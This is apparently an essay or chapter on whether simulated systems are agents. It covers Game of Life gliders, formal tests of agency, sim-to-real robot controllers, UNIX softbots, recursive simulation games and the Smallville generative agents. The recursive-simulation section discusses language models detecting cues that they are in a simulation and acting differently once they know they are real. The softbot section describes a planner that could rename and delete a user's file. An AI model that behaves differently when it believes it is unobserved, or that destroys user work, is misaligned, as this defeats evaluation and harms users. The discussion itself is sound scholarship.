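In *Redrawing the Boundary between Organism and Environment*, Taylor (2004) gave patterns in the Game of Life a task and let evolution find ways of doing it. His system, EvoCA, has two layers. The first is an ordinary Life grid, in this experiment 75 by 75 cells with opposite edges joined. The second holds a genome, a list of genes that can each set one nearby cell to live or dead. A gene acts either at a fixed step or whenever a particular cell next to its target is in a particular state.

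The genome sat in the middle of a limited area, and its genes could set only the cells inside that area. Just outside, on the left and the right, were two places where Taylor could put a signal, a square of four live cells. There was also a goal area on each side. He tested every genome under three conditions:

| Signal | Activity that earned a reward | Activity that incurred a penalty |
|---|---|---|
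| Left | In the left goal area | In the right goal area |
| Right | In the right goal area | In the left goal area |
| None | None | In either goal area |

The signal is a square of four live cells, which never changes if left alone because each cell has three live neighbours, so it doesn't send anything towards a goal area. A genetic algorithm bred new genomes from the ones that scored well, and in every experiment it produced organisms that did the task well. In some runs, the best organism launched a glider towards the correct side, and in others it set off a larger, more complicated spread of activity. Each gene set a single cell, and the gliders formed from those cells under the rules of Life.

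Taylor thinks it is right to say that such an organism responds to a signal, even though each cell merely follows its rule. He agrees that the organism is still following the grid's "laws of physics", but evolution kept the successful genomes because they behaved as if those four cells were a signal. This history gave the cells a meaning for the organism that they didn't have before. It also made "organism A responds to signal B by producing action C" a more informative description than a list of cell changes.

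Taylor's argument conflates the claim that the organism responds to the signal with the claim that the four cells indicate something to it. The first claim doesn't depend on the genome's history. If someone typed in an identical genome by hand, it would send activity left, right or nowhere under the same conditions, so it would respond in the sense that its behaviour depended on the signal. The second claim does seem to depend on history, because nothing in a single run shows that activity on the left is the correct response to a signal on the left.

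EvoCA only partly removes the programmer's label, since the genome has its own layer and an active gene overrides the normal rule for its target cell. Taylor intended this, because he wanted to replace the usual line between organism and environment with one between the genome and everything else, including the organism's own body. He expected critics to ask "Where are the organisms?" and answered that an organism's body is whatever activity its genome sets off. A membrane might evolve if it were useful. In a second version, many genomes shared a grid, and after about 10,000 steps a pattern of vertical stripes appeared that could regenerate when disturbed. Over the next 20,000 steps it spread across the whole grid, with no visible line between one organism's body and the next.

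Beer therefore treats a glider's five live cells as an individual with its own surroundings, whereas the same five cells crossing Taylor's grid are something an organism does, and arguably part of its body.

### Formal tests for an agent

Several researchers have tried to replace such judgements with a test. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's choice between the physical and the intentional stance into a calculation. A "device" description states which output follows each input. An "agent" description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take one of the best steps towards it. If the two kinds of description start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

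P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Orseau and colleagues compared agent and device descriptions of a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, each move depends on the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it, while in the agent descriptions the triangle is heading for one of the balloons. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions made its path about 940 times as probable as the device descriptions did. The agent descriptions still fit better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. The device descriptions fit better for running in circles and turning at walls, so a Goomba would probably count as a device too.

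This test can't find the glider in a grid because it assumes "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs. It also scores only what a system actually did. The experimenters could choose the triangle's moves themselves, and a recording of the trip to the magenta balloon would score the same as a program that had worked out the route.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make this second criticism in *Discovering Agents* with the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is ideal for reducing the flow of water, but it would not have been bigger if the pipe had been wider. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour "if their actions influenced the world in a different way".

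Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

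and if it goes left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose an experimenter changes q to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. It should also go left if q stays at 0.9 but the ice becomes so slippery that p falls to 0.25, because it will then usually slide to the right. The experimenter can conclude that the mouse chooses its direction for the sake of the cheese.

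The test is stricter than the modest definition. If an engineer replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still sends "on" when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so by this test it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent, and they think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from such a process.

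### Applying the test to the glider

To test a glider, we need something it does and a consequence of doing it. We can use continuing on its diagonal course as the act and still existing 20 steps later as the consequence. We can then change the consequence by placing live cells further along its path, arranged to destroy it.

The glider does not turn aside. Its next state depends only on its own cells and the 24 around them, so it keeps going until something reaches those 24 cells, and by then most combinations of states there destroy it. Repeating the trial a thousand times makes no difference, because each glider starts from the same configuration and carries nothing over from earlier collisions. Beer found that when a glider survives an initial disturbance on an otherwise empty grid, its later state records exactly which classes of disturbance it has been through. But the glider doesn't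 use this record to avoid anything, so it fails the test.

We can test whether a glider adapts, although we can change only its surroundings, as we did with the cells in its path. An engineer can replace a heater and leave the thermostat as it was, but in Life the same rule determines both what a glider becomes and how it affects the cells around it. If we changed the rule so that a dead cell needed four live neighbours to become live, the glider would fall apart at the next step, and we would learn nothing about its goals.

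The result changes if we include the process that created the glider. If Taylor had swapped his rewards, so that a signal on the left called for activity on the right, evolution would presumably have produced genomes that launched gliders the other way. An EvoCA organism taken together with its evolution therefore passes, like the thermostat with its designers. But a glider can also form by chance in a random grid, without any such process, and it could be identical cell for cell to one launched by an evolved organism. So it seems best to attribute the goal to the evolutionary process, or perhaps to the organism it produced, and not to the glider.

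The Game of Life could still contain agents, even though the glider fails the test. People have built working computers inside it, using streams of gliders as signals, and it can calculate anything that a computer can. A large enough pattern could run a program that learns from the results of its actions. That program would pass the test, although every cell in the pattern would follow the same two rules as a glider's cells.

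### Whether the boundary is a matter of choice

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no test can say whether a system is an agent until somebody has made certain choices, which together they call a reference frame. They start from the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues and divide it into four conditions, each of which requires a choice:

- *A boundary.* Someone has to decide what belongs to the system.
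- *A source of action.* A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over doesn't seem to be the source of its own fall, while a bird does seem to be the source of its wingbeats. But the answer depends on which causes we include in the description, as Kenton and colleagues say of their own test.
- *A goal.* We could say that a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. We need some principle for dismissing goals like this one.
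- *Adaptation.* A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but always the same output for the same input. Whether that counts as adapting depends on which changes we decide to count.

The glider illustrates the first choice. A sixth live cell appearing beside its five live cells is an event in its environment if the glider consists of only those five, but damage to the glider if it consists of 22 cells. We could also ignore the division between glider and environment. *Bittorio revisited* (Beer, 2019) describes the two separately for small enough grids, then shows how the glider's possible lives fit into a single map of all the grid's states.

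The same choice arises outside simulations, so it isn't a reason to think that simulated agents exist only in the eye of the beholder. Abel and colleagues mention the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, a real thermostat's output is heat if we count the heater as part of it and an electrical signal if we don't. They also cite Nan Jiang's example of a learning program built on a neural network, where we could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers. The choice would be the same whether the program controlled a robot or a character in a game.

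Abel and colleagues go too far when they call these choices arbitrary. Once we have decided that a glider is 22 cells, anyone who repeats Beer's calculation will get 93,788 survivable combinations. Some boundaries are also more useful than others. A boundary around a fixed square of the grid would contain a glider for a few steps and then nothing, and we would learn little from its contents about what happens next. Abel and colleagues present their argument as philosophical, not as a formal proof, and they suggest that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict and explain.

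Other researchers hope to calculate the boundary. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) suggests that one could in principle search all the patterns in a grid, over time as well as space, for those that sustain themselves in the way Beer describes. *When is an action caused from within* (2019) studies simulated creatures with boundaries fixed in advance, and proposes using integrated information theory to find out which elements really make up an agent. But applying the theory as Tononi does would mean looking for the boundary among the computer's transistors, not the grid's cells.

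A more basic objection is that an agent can't depend on somebody else to draw its boundary. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues that this would lead to an infinite regress, because if an outside agent has to separate a system from its environment, another agent has to do the same for the outside agent, and so on. This is a good objection to the view that observers create boundaries, but it has less force against the view that they choose which of several existing boundaries to describe. A bacterium's membrane, for example, keeps some molecules in and others out even when no biologist is observing it.

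A glider's ring of dead cells is less of a boundary than a bacterium's membrane is, because it doesn't keep anything out. In this respect a glider is more like a whirlpool, which lasts for a while and can sink a small boat, although nobody can say exactly where it ends. A whirlpool is as physical as a bacterium, so the glider's edge is vague because of the kind of pattern it is, not because a computer calculates it.

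## A robot controller trained in simulation and moved to a real robot

A robot's controller is a separate program from the simulation it is trained in. Engineers can train it with a simulated body in a simulated room, then copy it to the computer that runs a real robot. A glider can't be moved out of its grid this way, because the same rule governs both the glider and its surroundings. If the controller makes choices on the real robot, it is hard to say what it lacked in the simulation, where it was doing the same kind of calculation.

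### Training a robot hand in many simulations

Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, can take millions of attempts, which would be slow on a real robot and would wear it out. In OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) therefore trained a controller entirely in simulation to turn a block in the palm of a five-fingered robot hand to a requested orientation. About 12 times a second, the controller received the positions of the fingertips and the block and sent back target angles for the joints. It earned points for bringing the block closer to the requested orientation and 5 more for reaching it, and lost 20 for dropping the block. A network of 384 machines produced about two years of simulated experience per hour.

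The simulation was only a rough copy of the real hand. It applied forces directly to the joints, whereas the real hand pulls on tendons, and it treated the fingers as rigid. A controller trained in one such simulation may come to depend on its peculiarities. To prevent this, the program changed the simulated world from one attempt to the next, a method called domain randomization. The block's size ranged from 95% to 105% of its usual value, the weights of the block and the hand's parts from 50% to 150%, and friction from 70% to 130%. The program also altered gravity, delayed some commands and gave the block small random pushes. A controller that copes with these variations is more likely to cope with the real hand.

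Each test counted how many times in a row the hand reached a new orientation, up to a maximum of 50.

| Controller | Where it ran | Median successes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with randomization | Simulation | 50 |
| Trained with randomization | Real hand | 13 |
| Trained without randomization | Real hand | 0 |
| Trained with randomization, but without a memory | Real hand | 3 to 3.5 |

Memory helps because the controller doesn't know in advance which physics it is dealing with. After the hand had manipulated a simulated block for five seconds, Andrychowicz and colleagues could tell from the controller's memory, in 80% of cases, whether the block was bigger or smaller than average. The real hand also had problems that the simulation lacked, such as a screw hole that sometimes caught the edge of an object.

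A year later, OpenAI used the same hand to solve a Rubik's cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a training program that automatically widened the range of simulated conditions as the controller improved. An ordinary solving program worked out which faces to turn, and the controller had to turn them without dropping the cube. In ten trials, the best controller completed a sequence of 15 face rotations 60% of the time and a sequence of 26 rotations, enough for the hardest scramble, 20% of the time. The cube contained sensors that reported the angles of its faces. When the controller relied on cameras instead, the success rates fell to 20% and zero.

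### Two transfers from 2026

In open surgery, a retractor is a tool that holds tissue out of the way. The surgeon usually positions it, and an assistant then takes over. In *SimRetract*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a robot arm to do the assistant's part. A scripted program that knew the simulated retractor's exact position produced 1,500 demonstrations. In 1,000 of these, the program started slightly off course and corrected itself. The controller learned to imitate the demonstrations using only what a real robot could measure.

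Wang and colleagues then tested the finished controller in 50 simulated trials and 50 real ones, in which a surgeon held the retractor in a model of an abdomen. It grasped the retractor in 94% of the simulated trials and 90% of the real ones. In 78% of the real trials, the tissue also stayed where the surgeon wanted it after the handover.

This close match depended on other software that blanked out everything except the retractor in each image before the controller received it. A version trained on whole images did almost as well in simulation, grasping the retractor in 88% of trials, but succeeded in only 22% of trials on the real robot.

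Language models can also operate robots. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B, which accepts images as well as text. In each round, the model received camera images and the position of the robot's arm, reasoned in words, and gave the next position for the gripper. Conventional software then moved the joints. In training, each attempt received a reward of 1 if the simulator reported success and 0 otherwise.

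The final model then controlled a real two-armed robot that had played no part in its training. It had to pick up various objects or push three blocks into a line, and it succeeded in 18 of 30 trials. The original model succeeded in none, and a version that had practised only other tasks, with a simulated single arm, succeeded in seven. The final model's success rates on the same kinds of task in simulation were 71% and 79%. Thirty trials are too few to show how much performance dropped in the transfer, because 18 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 42% to 75%.

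Controllers generally perform better in simulation than on a real robot. *SO-101 Bench* (2026), which compares controllers on matched simulated and real tasks, found that every controller succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In 57 pairs of attempts, a controller succeeded in simulation and failed on the real robot, while the reverse happened in ten. One controller put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in three of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily knocked it out of place.

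### What was missing before?

These transfers support an argument that simulated controllers make real choices:

1. On the real robot, the controller chooses what the arm does, at least in the thin sense in which a thermostat program selects "on" or "off".
2. Moving the controller to the robot did not change it.
3. Whether a system chooses depends on how it gets from its inputs to its outputs.
4. Therefore the controller also chose in the simulation.

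People who think that no program ever chooses anything will reject the first step, but their objection has nothing to do with simulation.

The second step is almost literally true of the retractor controller, because Wang and colleagues used the same saved version in both sets of trials. The real test should be compared with the simulated test rather than with training, because during training the controller was still changing and wasn't moving a simulated arm, only learning from records of what the scripted program had done. The step fits the language model less closely. Its internal settings stayed the same, but its input changed, because Tang and colleagues gave it a new prompt describing the real robot's cameras and coordinates.

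The second step is also true only of the controller. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots run by general-purpose models, defines an embodied agent as a model, the software around it and a body. By that definition, the transfer replaces part of the agent, its simulated body. This is a sensible way to count agents, but it doesn't explain why a new arm would turn something that wasn't a choice into a choice.

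The simulations lacked some physical details, such as the screw holes and the light plastic bin, which may help explain the lower success rates on real robots. But success rates don't measure agency. If they did, most of these controllers would have been better agents in simulation than in reality. A controller's success can also fall sharply between one real setting and another. In 2019 Akkaya and colleagues modified the robot hand and its surroundings and reran the unchanged 2018 controller, whose median fell from 13 successes to two. This drop gives no reason to think that the controller made real choices in 2018 and only simulated ones in 2019.

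### Was the simulated run only a rehearsal?

In the simulated trials, no physical retractor moved and no surgeon let go of one. One reply is therefore that only the real robot acts, and that the simulated run was a rehearsal. But people make real choices in rehearsals. A pilot in a flight simulator decides to pull up, even though she has no passengers to save.

A critic could answer that actors and pilots bring minds to the rehearsal and the controller has nothing comparable. That may be so, but copying the controller to a robot doesn't give it a mind, so the objection counts equally against its choices on the real arm.

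The word "rehearsal" also implies a performance to come. Suppose two laboratories run identical copies of a controller in identical simulations on Monday. On Friday one laboratory installs its copy in a real robot, while the other laboratory never uses its copy. If the simulated run counted as choosing only because of its later use, the installation on Friday would determine whether the first copy had chosen anything on Monday. It seems more reasonable that both copies did the same thing on Monday, even though only one turned out to be useful.

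*Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche et al., 2026) describes Ace, a robot built by Sony. The controllers Ace uses during rallies learned entirely in simulation, one shot at a time. Each learned to return the ball in a particular way, such as with heavy topspin. They didn't learn to win, because nobody could model human opponents well enough to simulate a match. In April 2025 Ace won three of its five matches against elite players and lost both of its matches against professionals. *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (Sony AI, 2026) reports that after further improvements, Ace beat seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026.

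The real matches had opponents, umpires and a score, which the simulation lacked, but these did not give the rally controllers a new goal. Every 32 milliseconds, the controller in use still chose the movement that would best return one ball in the way it had learned. The engineers aimed to win, and so to some extent did the separate part of Ace that picks its serves, since it can take into account the estimated chance of winning the rally.

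### A cup that may not be there

The third step of the argument is open to an objection about what a controller's states mean. Chalmers exempts knowledge from his rule that mental properties depend only on a system's internal organization, because knowledge also depends on the environment. Someone who knows there is a cup on the table would no longer know it if we moved her to a room where the table is bare, even if nothing in her head changed. On some philosophical accounts, what a belief is about also depends on the believer's surroundings. Chalmers says that in such cases the internal organization still contributes as much as a brain does, and the environment contributes the rest.

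Suppose a camera image causes a controller to store "cup, 30 cm ahead" and send the command to reach forward and close the gripper. The controller could receive the same image in at least four situations.

| What produces the image | What the controller stores | Command | Is there a cup for the gripper to close on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real cup | "Cup, 30 cm ahead" | Reach and close | Yes |
| A photograph of a cup, held in front of the camera | "Cup, 30 cm ahead" | Reach and close | No |
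| A simulated cup | "Cup, 30 cm ahead" | Reach and close | Yes, a simulated one |
| An old image of a simulated cup that the program has since deleted | "Cup, 30 cm ahead" | Reach and close | No |

The controller initially does the same thing in all four runs. Whether it is right depends on the environment, but not on whether the environment is simulated, since it can be mistaken about a simulated table as well as a real one. The runs will soon diverge, because after the gripper closes on nothing, the next reading will show that it is empty, and the controller may try something else.

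It is less clear what the stored word "cup" refers to in the simulation. If a state is about whatever normally causes it, then during training it was about data in a computer, and it may come to be about real cups only after the controller has spent some time on the real robot. If it is about whatever the designers meant it to track, it was about real cups all along, and in the simulation it was always false. Chalmers's exception allows either answer. (A controller this simple may have no beliefs at all, but the same question arises for the information it stores.)

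The exception therefore limits what the transfer argument can prove. "It chose to pick up a cup" may be true of the controller only at the real table. But in all four situations, the controller selected the command to close the gripper and would have selected another if the image had shown a bare table. A description of this second kind is enough to say that the controller chose.

### Real files and simulated files

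An agent may not need a robot body to act in the outside world. In the early 1990s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that AI research should be based on mobile robots. Etzioni (1993) replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that researchers could also study complete agents in real software environments, such as operating systems and databases.

*Building Softbots for UNIX*, by Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, describes an agent of this kind called a softbot, short for software robot, which senses and acts by issuing commands to an operating system. The UNIX command "ls", which lists the files in a directory, is one of its sensors, and "mv", which moves or renames a file, is one of its effectors. The softbot could carry out requests such as compressing, at midnight, every file larger than ten megabytes that nobody had modified for over a week. It planned its own sequence of commands and tried another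 way if one failed.

The softbot's mistakes could destroy a user's work. Suppose a user wants to delete a file called "core-dump", and the softbot first has to find a file with that name. A poorly designed planner could meet this goal by renaming the user's article, "paper.tex", to "core-dump". The next command would then delete the article. Etzioni and colleagues prevented this by distinguishing goals to find something out from goals to make something true. They also let users add a "hands-off" condition, for example to forbid the softbot to delete any files.

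If the softbot did delete the article, its author would have lost real work, because the file, like a bid on an auction site, was the real thing and not a representation of it. Etzioni and colleagues call software environments real, "in contrast to simulated physical environments". The softbot is therefore an embedded agent, like a trading program on a live exchange, even though its world, like the simulated cup, consists of bits.

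Testing a softbot raises a problem that doesn't come up with cups. An engineer might copy the user's files to a spare machine and let the softbot practise there. If it deletes "paper.tex", it deletes a real file, because a copy of a text file is a text file. The user loses nothing, since the original is safe. So the deletion is only a test if nobody is relying on that copy, and the softbot can't find that out by listing the files.

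### Agents that cannot tell which world they are in

A softbot that gets the same listing on both machines can't tell which one it is on, so it has to follow the same policy on both. This could affect what is rational for it to do. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses such uncertainty to explain how two AI agents that can't otherwise trust each other might cooperate.

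The main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point each.

Suppose that a device first simulates the two agents playing this game and shows the result to the real agents. This doesn't help if the simulated agents see no simulation. An agent who sees a simulation then knows that she is real and that her choice can no longer influence the other player, so she defects.

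Kovarik and colleagues therefore give the simulated agents a device of their own, and so on at each level below. To keep the chain finite, each device has a small chance, say 1%, of not running. The deepest pair chooses first, the pair above watches and chooses next, and the real pair chooses last. Only the real pair's choices determine the points, and all the agents, real and simulated, care only about those points. Each agent cooperates unless someone has defected in a simulation it has seen.

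Consider an agent that has seen 40 nested simulations, all ending in cooperation. Given that the chain contains at least 40 simulations, there is a 1% chance that it contains exactly 40, in which case this agent is real. Otherwise there are more levels above, and the agent is simulated. If it is real and defects, it gets 5 instead of 3. If it is simulated and defects, every pair above it will see this and defect, so the real agents will get 1 instead of 3. The expected change from defecting is

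0.01 × (5 − 3) + 0.99 × (1 − 3) = −1.96

so the agent does better to cooperate. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the whole arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the game repeatedly without a fixed end, a setting in which cooperation is known to be possible. The equivalence also has a disadvantage. As in repeated games, one agent can use the threat of defection to force the other to accept an unfair deal.

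In this game, a simulated agent's choice has consequences outside the simulation, although it moves nothing there. The real agents watch what it does and respond, and the information they get this way changes how many points they receive. If simulated choices were only rehearsals, it would be hard to explain why the simulated agent has a reason to choose one way over the other.

The calculation works only if the agents can't distinguish the simulation from reality, and Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge that this condition can be a problem. An agent might pick up clues without anyone planning it. The memory of OpenAI's hand controller reflected the size of the block, and a similar controller's memory might well differ between a simulated hand and a real one. That controller would only use the information to adjust its grip, but a language model could use such clues to reason about whether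 it is in a simulation. A prompt that describes the robot and its cameras may supply more of them.

In the simpler version of the device, the simulated agents might cooperate every time, but an agent that knows it is real has no reason to do the same. So anyone who uses a simulation to predict what an agent will do in reality needs the two to look alike to the agent. A difference too small to affect the task, such as the grain of a tabletop, could still let the agent tell them apart.

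## Characters played by a language model

The soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* choose from a list of goals and actions that a designer wrote for them. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Google built a small simulated town whose 25 inhabitants have no such list. A language model, a program that continues text, writes their plans, memories and conversations. It is harder to say what the agent is in this town, because the same model plays every inhabitant and also determines some of what happens around them.

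### A town of 25 characters

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, describe the town, Smallville, which resembles the game *The Sims* and has houses, a café, a college and a pharmacy. Each character begins as one paragraph of ordinary English. John Lin's paragraph says that he keeps the pharmacy, likes helping people, and loves his family: his wife Mei, a professor, and his son Eddy, who studies music theory. The program splits this paragraph into statements and stores them as John's first memories. It then adds three kinds of entry to his memory file:

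- Observations record what the character does or sees nearby, such as "The refrigerator is empty".
- Reflections are general conclusions that the model draws from recent entries, two or three times a day. After several entries about Klaus Mueller's reading and writing, it concludes that Klaus is dedicated to his research.
- Plans divide the day into five to eight parts, then into hours, then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes.

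Without plans, the model chooses whatever seems plausible at the moment, and it had Klaus eat lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00.

The file soon becomes too long for the model to process at once, so the program scores each entry for recency, importance and relevance, scales each score to between 0 and 1, and adds the three together. Recency falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the entry. The model rates importance, giving 2 out of 10 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone on a date. Relevance measures how close the entry's meaning is to the current situation. Suppose John is watching his son. An entry about Eddy's music might score 0.6 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 2.0, and one about breakfast 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.2, so the model would receive the entry about music first.

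### One decision in the garden

At 4:56 pm on 13 February, John is home early from work and Eddy is taking a short walk. The program proceeds as follows:

1. It finds that Eddy is within John's range of vision and records in John's memory that he saw Eddy walking.
2. It retrieves what John knows about Eddy, and the model summarizes it. Eddy is John's son, has been composing a piece for a class, and likes to walk in the garden while he thinks about music.
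3. It gives the model this summary, a description of John and the new observation, and asks whether John should react.
4. The model answers that John could ask about the composition, and it rewrites John's plan from that moment on.
5. The model writes John's opening line, "Hey Eddy, how's the music composition project for your class coming along?" This counts as an event that Eddy observes, and the same procedure produces his answer, that the walks help to clear his head.

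In a footnote, Park and colleagues compare their characters to animated Disney characters and say that the behaviour does not imply "genuine agency". The comparison is misleading in one respect, because John, like a character in a running game but unlike one in a film, would have acted differently in different circumstances. He would not have spoken if Eddy had stayed indoors, and he would have asked about something else if his memory had contained nothing about a composition.

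### What the evaluation measured

After two days of game time, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters, asking, for example, what they would do if their breakfast were burning. A hundred people each watched a replay of one character's life and ranked five sets of answers by how believable they were. The resulting ratings work like chess ratings, so answers that win more comparisons get a higher number.

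| Who or what produced the answers | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| The model with observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| The model without reflections | 26.88 |
| The model without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| People writing in the character's voice | 22.95 |
| The model without any of the three | 21.21 |

Each kind of memory clearly affects what the characters say. But the program scored higher than the people in the fourth row, who make choices if anyone does. They were online workers whom Park and colleagues did not choose for their writing skill. We therefore can't tell from a believability rating whether something is an agent, just as we can't tell from a market's efficiency whether its traders think.

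The events in the town are more informative. At the start, only Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, knew about a Valentine's Day party, because the researchers had made her intend to hold one. Two days later, 13 of the 25 characters knew about it, and Park and colleagues traced each case to a conversation in that character's memory. The number of pairs who knew each other rose from about 50 to 222, of a possible 300. Five of the 12 guests came to the party. Of the other seven, three said they were too busy, and four said they would like to come but had made no plan to. This was a single run, so the exact numbers mean little, but nobody had scripted who would tell whom.

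Some mistakes came from the model rather than from anything in a character's life. Yuriko said her neighbour, Adam Smith, had written *The Wealth of Nations*. Isabella accepted almost every suggestion for her party, including a Shakespeare reading, and later said she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that training the model to be helpful made everyone in the town too cooperative.

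Yuriko's mistake resembles the fault Russell and Norvig warned about, in which a program uses facts that no sensor has delivered. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) describes a way to detect this with pairs of scenes that differ in one hidden fact. Suppose a character who knows no French overhears someone say in French where a key is. In one scene the key is in a jar, and in the other it is under a mat. If the character looks in the jar in the first scene and under the mat in the second, the model has used information the character could not have understood. A character who always guesses the mat will be right in one scene and wrong in the other, and the scoring cancels this out.

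### The model, the character or the loop

The agent in Smallville could be the language model, the character, or the model combined with the character's memory and the program that repeatedly queries both.

The model alone is a poor candidate. Given a series of words, or parts of words, it calculates how probable each possible next one is:

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

Another piece of software picks a word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. While the model is writing an answer, its output becomes part of its input. After that, it retains nothing unless the program supplies the text again. The model also simulates part of the environment. When Isabella makes an espresso, the program prompts the same model for the coffee machine's new state, and the model changes it from "off" to "brewing coffee". If we drew the boundary of the agent around the model,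 it would therefore include part of the coffee machine's simulation.

The combination fits Poole and Mackworth's description of a controller. John's memory file is the memory s(t), the sight of Eddy is the percept p(t), and the program uses the model to work out what to store and what to do. John's actions change what he observes next and serve the aims in his description and plans. So the combination meets the modest definition of an agent. The town has 25 such combinations, which share a model as the Santa Fe traders shared a processor.

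The name "John Lin" can refer to this combination or to a pharmacist with a wife and a son. The pharmacist exists only in the sense that the text describes him, since there is no actual pharmacy or marriage. But the text also describes John as loving his family and knowing what his son Eddy is working on, and philosophers disagree about whether such descriptions could be true of anything in the computer.

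### Role-play without an actor

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a chatbot plays a character. The underlying model, trained on a vast amount of human writing, continues a dialogue as a person who fitted the opening description would. In their view, we can say that the character believes or wants something, as we can of a character in a play, but not that the system does. They write that the simulator, meaning the model and the procedure for picking words, "has no agency of its own, not even in a degraded sense".

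Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to support their view of how a language model plays characters. A chatbot agrees to think of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits, so it had never settled on one. They think characters work the same way. The model keeps open a range of characters consistent with the text so far, and each new word narrows the range.

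This is convincing for a chatbot that has only the conversation to go on. But as they point out, the chatbot could settle on an object by recording it in a hidden note, and the characters in Smallville have such notes. At 4:56 the program might have drawn different words and left John standing silently in the garden. But once his new plan is in the file, the model works from it, and regenerating a later reply will not change the plan.

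*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tracked a pattern in a model's internal activity that represents whether statements are factual. In a scripted argument between two language models about whether they were conscious, the pattern flipped back and forth as the model took each side. The paper attributes this to role-playing and not to a deeper change in what the model knows. If so, it would be a mistake to conclude that the model believes whatever its current character asserts, although the model could still have beliefs that it stores in some other way.

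One difficulty with the idea of role-play is that it normally requires somebody to play the role. Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, points out that people pretend on purpose, knowing that the appearance is false, and that a language model is not an individual who decides to pretend. According to the blog post *You've never talked to a language model* (2023), the model is the author of a character who is no more real than Hamlet, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes language models as "actors or authors". But actors and authors are agents who choose what their characters do. If the simulator has no agency and the character is only a role, then neither of them chose John's question, although something in the computer selected it. The obvious candidate for what selected it is the combination of model, memory and program.

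Shanahan and colleagues say that a chatbot acts but does not act *for itself*, and only plays a character who does. They concede, however, that this distinction "starts to look a little moot" if the chatbot can affect the world through its user or by sending email. Someone who sends money to a chatbot playing a swindler still loses real money.

John cannot email anybody, so on their view the distinction still matters in Smallville, and he only plays at acting for himself. But the concession is best understood as a point about practical importance. If an engineer connected John to a real email account, his controller would choose his words as it did before, like the robot controllers that were moved from a simulated arm to a real one.

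### Beliefs in a file

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents, a term that covers systems like those in Smallville, really have beliefs and desires. Dung and Thormann (2026) class them as "inflationists", who think that mental states help to explain what language models can do. Deflationists answer that the models have no real mentality. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for two things in a language model: internal representations and dispositions to act. Both are unusually easy to find in Smallville, because the representations are English sentences in a file. We can set out the case for John in three steps:

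1. A belief is a state with a certain causal role. Seeing or hearing something produces it, and together with desires it guides action. A desire also has a causal role, which is to direct action towards some outcome.
2. In the day that Park and colleagues trace, Eddy tells John about his composition, the program stores this, and John passes the news on to Mei when she asks. Later, a stored statement about the composition leads John to ask Eddy how it is going. The statement that John loves his family is also in the file and influences what the model has him do.
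3. John therefore has states that play the roles of belief and desire, and so has beliefs and desires.

Eddy being only a simulated student doesn't affect this argument. John's entries depend on what happens in the town and can be wrong about it. If someone changes a room after he leaves, his record of it stays out of date until he returns.

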